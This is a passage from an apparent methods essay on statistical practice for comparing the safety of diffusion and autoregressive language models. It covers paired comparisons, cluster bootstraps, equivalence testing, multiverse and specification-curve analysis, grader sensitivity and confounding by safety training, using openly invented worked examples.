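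The study measured general answer quality, and verdicts on harmfulness may be steadier. Still, a tester who uses a grader to flag individual answers for review should run it more than once. A consistent grader can also be inaccurate. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, reruns changed only 5.6% of outcomes, but the share of prompts graded as ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

### Paired prompts and related prompts

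If both models answer the same requests, the tester can compare them request by request. Some requests are likely to draw harmful answers from almost any model, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Here is an invented result for 500 requests:

| | Diffusion answer harmful | Diffusion answer harmless |
|---|---|---|
| AR answer harmful | 70 | 30 |
| AR answer harmless | 10 | 390 |

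The AR model's rate is 20% and the diffusion model's is 16%. If the tester treats these as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 9, so the result is inconclusive. The paired calculation uses only the requests on which the models differ. With $b$ requests on which only the AR model failed and $c$ on which only the diffusion model failed,

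$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{500}\sqrt{40-0.8}=0.0125$$

Pairing reduces the standard error to 1.3 points and narrows the interval to between 1.5 and 6.5 points, without requiring any extra answers. It does not address variation between recipes, because each side still has only one model.

Related prompts have the opposite effect. Attack collections often contain many rewordings or translations of one underlying request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each request appears in $m$ versions whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

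$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 50 requests, ten versions of each, and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 91 unrelated ones. At a rate of 20%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points instead of 1.8.

The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by repeatedly drawing groups of related prompts from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score each time. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on safety training in many languages, uses 2,000 draws. Each draw selects original requests along with all the translations and templates made from them.

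### When "no significant difference" means very little

A small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose two models each answer 100 requests, and their attack success rates are 20% and 22%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to 13 points. The second model's attack success rate could be 13 points higher than the first's, so it would be wrong to report that the two are equally safe.

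Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the tester chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual method then runs two tests, one to rule out a difference beyond the margin in one direction and one for the other direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points:

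| Measured difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −7.5 to 11.5 | Undecided |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | Equivalent |
| 2.5 points | 1 to 4 | Different, but by too little to matter |

The last row shows that a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. The tester should give a reason for the margin, such as the number of extra harmful answers a company would accept, and publish it in advance, because someone who chooses it afterwards can make almost any two models count as equivalent.

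Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If both models have a true rate of 20%, a tester needs about 1,100 separate requests per model, or fewer with pairing, for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 5 points. Showing the same for two paradigms would take about 150 models on each side if recipes vary by 15 points and are not paired. Testers can therefore realistically show equivalence between two products, but hardly ever between two paradigms.

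### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Error bars also leave out the effect of the tester's choices, such as which grader to use or how to count broken answers. A specification is one complete set of these choices. A multiverse analysis runs the comparison under every reasonable specification and reports all the results. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method under this name in psychology. It covered only decisions about preparing data, and later users extended the method to the choice of statistical model.

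Their example was a study that had linked women's religiosity to fertility, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. The original analysis of 275 women gave a p-value of 0.012. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, and researchers commonly call a result significant when it is below 0.05.) Steegen et al. listed five decisions behind that number:

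- which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options)
- how to estimate the start of the next period (two)
- who counts as single (three)
- whether and how to exclude women with irregular cycles (three)
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two)

Most of the options came from earlier papers by the same researchers. They combine in 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 ways, of which 60 were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result, including the published one. If there were no effect, about 6 of 120 p-values would fall below 0.05 on average, so the multiverse looks much like what chance would produce.

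Specification curve analysis is closely related to multiverse analysis. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes three steps: identify the specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant; display all the results in one graph; and test them jointly. The upper part of the graph shows the estimates from lowest to highest, and the lower part marks which options produced each one. The more the marks for an option cluster at one end, the more that decision affects the result. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) used this method to reanalyze an earlier study and found that few specifications reproduced the original findings, and that the choice of how to model time strongly affected whether they held.

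The joint test checks whether the curve as a whole, for instance its median, is more extreme than expected if every specification had a true effect of zero. To compare two language models, a tester could randomly decide for each request whether to swap the models' labels, recalculate every specification, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a median as large as the real one. This accounts for random variation in the prompts and answers, but not in the recipes.

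The method can also show that a finding is robust. *Specification curve analysis* (2020), the published version of the method, applied it to three findings from two papers, one on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and the other on the effect of giving hurricanes female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

### How to run one

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a step-by-step guide for researchers in any field. Adapted to a comparison of two language models, it looks like this:

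1. State the estimand and the number to track, such as the gap in attack success rate.
2. List every decision between the weights and that number, with the options for each.
3. Keep the options that a reviewer would accept on their own, and remove combinations that do not work together.
4. Publish the list, the reasons for it and the planned analysis before running anything.
5. Run every specification, or a planned sample if there are too many.
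6. Plot every result with its error bar, and look for the decisions that change its size or sign.

The number of specifications grows quickly. Five decisions with four options each already give 1,024, as Gu, Jun and Althoff (2023) note in *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis*. They found that programming errors are a major obstacle because a fault may appear only in certain combinations of options, and their tool first runs a much smaller set to catch such faults early. It also helps to separate decisions that require the models to generate new answers, such as temperature, from those that require only new grades or a new calculation, which take far less work.

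In a hypothetical multiverse analysis, a tester compares a diffusion model with an AR model on the same 400 harmful requests and varies four things: the rule for matching the decoders (three options), the length limit (512 or 1,024 tokens), the grader (two options) and whether broken answers count as harmless or are left out. This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. Only changes to the matching rule or length limit require new answers, so each model needs six sets of 400 answers. That is 4,800 in total, not counting trial runs to match entropy.

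The table gives the AR model's attack success rate minus the diffusion model's, in points. A positive number means that the diffusion model looks safer, and each cell covers four specifications:

| Matching rule | Broken answers count as harmless | Broken answers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Equal running time | 7 to 9 | 1 to 3 |
| Equal output entropy | 3 to 5 | −3 to −1 |

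The diffusion model looks safer in 20 of the 24 specifications, and the median gap is 3.5 points. Length and grader each move the gap by only one point. Leaving out broken answers lowers the gap by 6 points, and matching entropy lowers it by 5. Neither change reverses the result alone, but the two together do, so a tester who varied one decision at a time from the recommended settings would have missed the reversal.

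The 83% is the share of specifications in which the diffusion model wins, not the probability that it is safer. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this "illusion of probability", in which readers mistake the most frequent result for the most likely one. The specifications share the same requests and many of the same answers, so they are not independent evidence. The share also depends on which specifications the tester includes. If the tester added a fourth matching rule that behaved just like the recommended settings, the diffusion model would win in 28 of 32 specifications, or 88%, although the tester would have learned nothing new.

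It is safer to treat the result from every acceptable specification as possibly correct. In this example, the gap could then be anywhere from −3 to 10 points, before allowing for chance. Each specification has a standard error of 2 points, so chance could explain the negative results but almost certainly not the largest positive ones.

### Optimizers, batch sizes and fairness

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) proposed multiverse analysis for machine learning, where reported gains often come from training settings rather than the new idea. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) applied the method.

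Settings such as the learning rate are continuous, so nobody can try every value. Bell and colleagues used a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts results at untried settings and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. They trained networks at an initial spread of settings, fitted the surrogate to the results, chose the next settings to reduce the total uncertainty most, and repeated the cycle. This method maps the whole space, including the parts where a claim fails, whereas ordinary tuning would concentrate on the best-looking region.

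Bell and colleagues first examined a dispute over optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. An earlier study had reported that SGD with momentum gave better results than the popular Adam. The advantage disappeared in replications that tuned epsilon, a small constant in Adam. Bell's team trained image classifiers at 96 combinations of learning rate and epsilon and measured the difference in accuracy between the two optimizers. SGD was more accurate across a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam was more accurate below about 0.001. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference, and epsilon for almost none.

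They concluded that the choice of optimizer may matter little once the learning rate is suitable. However, each comparison gave both optimizers the same learning rate, although Adam usually works best at lower rates than SGD. In much of the region where SGD did better, it may therefore have been well tuned while Adam was badly tuned. A multiverse analysis of two paradigms has the same limitation if it always gives both the same settings, because it never compares them at their best when their best settings differ.

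The second case concerned batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update. Several studies had found that networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues varied batch size, learning rate, network and data set. On two of the three data sets, accuracy stayed high as batch size increased, as long as the learning rate increased with it. They found no consistent evidence that large batches reduce accuracy. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since accuracy would fall in a study that raised only the batch size.

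The evidence for this interaction is weaker than for the optimizer result. The odds in favour of a model with an interaction over one without were only about 1.7 to 1, or 3 to 1 without the third data set, on which every network failed. Bell and colleagues also discarded more than half of their 224 runs because the networks did not train well enough. The whole project used 1,138 hours of processor time and cost about $775. A similar search over full training runs of large language models would cost far more, but a search over decoder settings would not.

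*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) applies multiverse analysis to the fairness of automated decisions about people. It addresses fairness hacking, in which someone chooses the design or evaluation that makes a system look fair. Reporting the results of every reasonable way of scoring the system makes such a choice visible. The same reporting would help guard against selective safety claims by companies that sell models from one of the two paradigms.

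### Language-model evaluation in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no published multiverse analysis that compares AR and diffusion models on safety. Related studies cover parts of the problem.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) is the closest safety study to a multiverse analysis, although it doesn't use the term. Zhang collected answers from six models to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4-6 grade them with 12 versions of the instructions. Half of the versions asked for a verdict on each claim in an answer, and the other half asked for a single verdict on the whole answer. Half gave the grader an expert persona. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, and rewording alone could change it by 20 percentage points.

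For a comparison, however, the gap between two models matters more than either score. Subtracting Claude Sonnet 4-6's rate from that of another model, GLM-5, gives a small multiverse from real data, in percentage points:

| Version of the instructions | Verdict on each claim | Verdict on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert persona, wording 1 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Expert persona, wording 2 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
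| Expert persona, wording 3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| No persona, wording 1 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| No persona, wording 2 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| No persona, wording 3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

Claude looks safer in all six versions that ask about each claim, by 3.8 points on average. In the other six, the average gap is almost exactly zero. Zhang found that wording affected the scores much more than asking about each claim did, but wording 3 raised both models' rates together and so had less effect on the gap. A decision can therefore change a published rate a lot and a comparison very little, or the reverse. Claude also graded its own answers, and a full multiverse analysis would add other graders. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate in all 12 versions, so large differences between models can persist across such changes.

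Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) varied the implementation of four benchmarks for three open models. On tests of social bias, toxic language and over-refusal, the implementation explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model. The choice of model mattered more only on TruthfulQA. The effect of the implementation also differed considerably between models, so using the same implementation for every model would not guarantee a fair comparison. Li et al. limit these conclusions to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on consumer hardware.

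*Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) tested the diffusion model LLaDA on the same school mathematics problems using several prompt templates with equivalent meanings. The choice of template could dominate comparisons between decoding methods. A multiverse analysis of safety in diffusion models should therefore vary the template as well as the decoder.

Larger multiverses exist in social science. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, by Crainic, Yee and Koh, studied language models that stand in for survey respondents, using 2,592 combinations of model, persona, framing and other choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed a study under 960 combinations of decisions, including the type of machine-learning model. In a comparison of paradigms, the type of model would be the treatment, and the multiverse would vary everything else.

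A tester with little time can instead follow Yorke's recommendation to choose a few alternative grader set-ups in advance and repeat each one unchanged, so that readers can separate the effect of a choice from ordinary variation between runs. When Yorke told the grader to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed, only 6.7 percentage points more than would have changed on average if the two set-ups had each been rerun.

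### How padding can bury an effect

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that a long list of specifications can hide a real effect. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that this can happen when the alternatives are poorly justified or too numerous. In the invented example, suppose the tester adds length limits of 16 and 32 tokens. Neither model can write anything harmful within those limits, so the gap is zero in all 24 new specifications. The median gap falls from 3.5 points to zero, and the share of specifications that favour the diffusion model falls from 83% to 42%. A reader who looked only at this summary would think that the diffusion model's advantage had disappeared, although the model is no less safe.

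Padding can also work the other way, by adding near-copies of the options that favour a result. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can still add or omit specifications selectively, and proposes collecting the options from many people instead. In a dispute over paradigms, developers of both kinds of model are the obvious people to ask.

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) makes a more basic criticism, that acceptable options are not always interchangeable, because they can measure different things, estimate different effects or differ in precision. Short and colleagues use this framework to narrow a multiverse by keeping the options that are equivalent for the stated purpose, dropping the others and reporting which cases are uncertain.

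The invented example fails this test because its specifications answer two different questions. Counting broken answers as harmless estimates how safe the diffusion model is as it runs today, while leaving them out estimates how safe its coherent answers are. The results are easier to understand as two multiverses of 12 specifications each. The diffusion model is safer by 3 to 10 points in every specification that counts broken answers as harmless, but the difference ranges from −3 to 4 points, with no clear winner, when they are left out. Some of the apparent uncertainty in the combined results therefore came from mixing the two questions. The matching rules also suit different claims, so a strict tester would divide the specifications again.

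Rohrer and colleagues report a similar case in political science, where a critic found that much of the variation came from specifications that were no longer justified once the analysis had a clear estimand. They add that mixed estimands are acceptable when the aim is to criticise a study, because they show what its researchers might have reported instead. A multiverse is harder to justify when its purpose is to answer the research question itself. Two teams ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers and digital technology and reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about what to include.

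Another reply is to filter out low-quality specifications. In *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis*, Riha, Siccha and colleagues (2024) remove statistical models that predict poorly or whose calculations are unreliable. They argue that people can agree on quality checks more easily than on which modelling choices are reasonable. A safety tester could likewise reject any specification in which the grader disagrees too often with human labels, or in which either model fails ordinary questions that it can normally answer. The tester must set these thresholds in advance and never filter on the size of the safety gap.

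Bell and colleagues accept that researchers must still choose what to vary, but think a range of settings is easier to defend than a single one. A range also gives critics something specific to extend. That is a good reason to publish the full table of results, so that a reader who rejects an option can remove it and recalculate.

No list of analysis decisions is likely to be complete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a project in which many teams of social scientists analysed the same question. The decisions the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

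### A confounder in every specification

A multiverse can show how a result depends on the choices it varies, but it cannot correct an error that all its specifications share. Let $\tau_s$ be the true effect of the paradigm under specification $s$, and let $B$ be the bias from a confounder, such as a difference in safety training. If the bias is the same throughout, the measured gap is

$$G_s=\tau_s+B$$

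and the average over all $S$ specifications is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_s G_s=\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \tau_s + B$$

Adding more specifications does not reduce the bias. The bias also doesn't widen the curve, so a badly biased comparison can look robust.

Suppose the diffusion model in the example had more refusal training than the AR model, and this accounts for 8 points of every gap. Without that difference, only 4 of the 24 specifications would favour the diffusion model, 3 would show no difference and 17 would favour the AR model. You could not detect this from the original 24 results. Testing released models such as Dream and Qwen2.5 under a thousand combinations of decoder, length and grader would have the same weakness, because Dream's extra training would be present in every combination.

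When there is only one model on each side, statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of the paradigm from that of safety training, because the two change together in every row of the data. To separate them, the tester has to train more models, for instance a control arm for a converted model, or copies of both models with each of several safety recipes. Safety training then becomes one of the decisions in the multiverse, and the tester can see how it affects the gap between the two sides. The extra models would also provide the repeated recipes needed for the error bars. A team that can either train two new models or run a thousand more specifications of the old pair will usually learn more about the paradigm from the new models.
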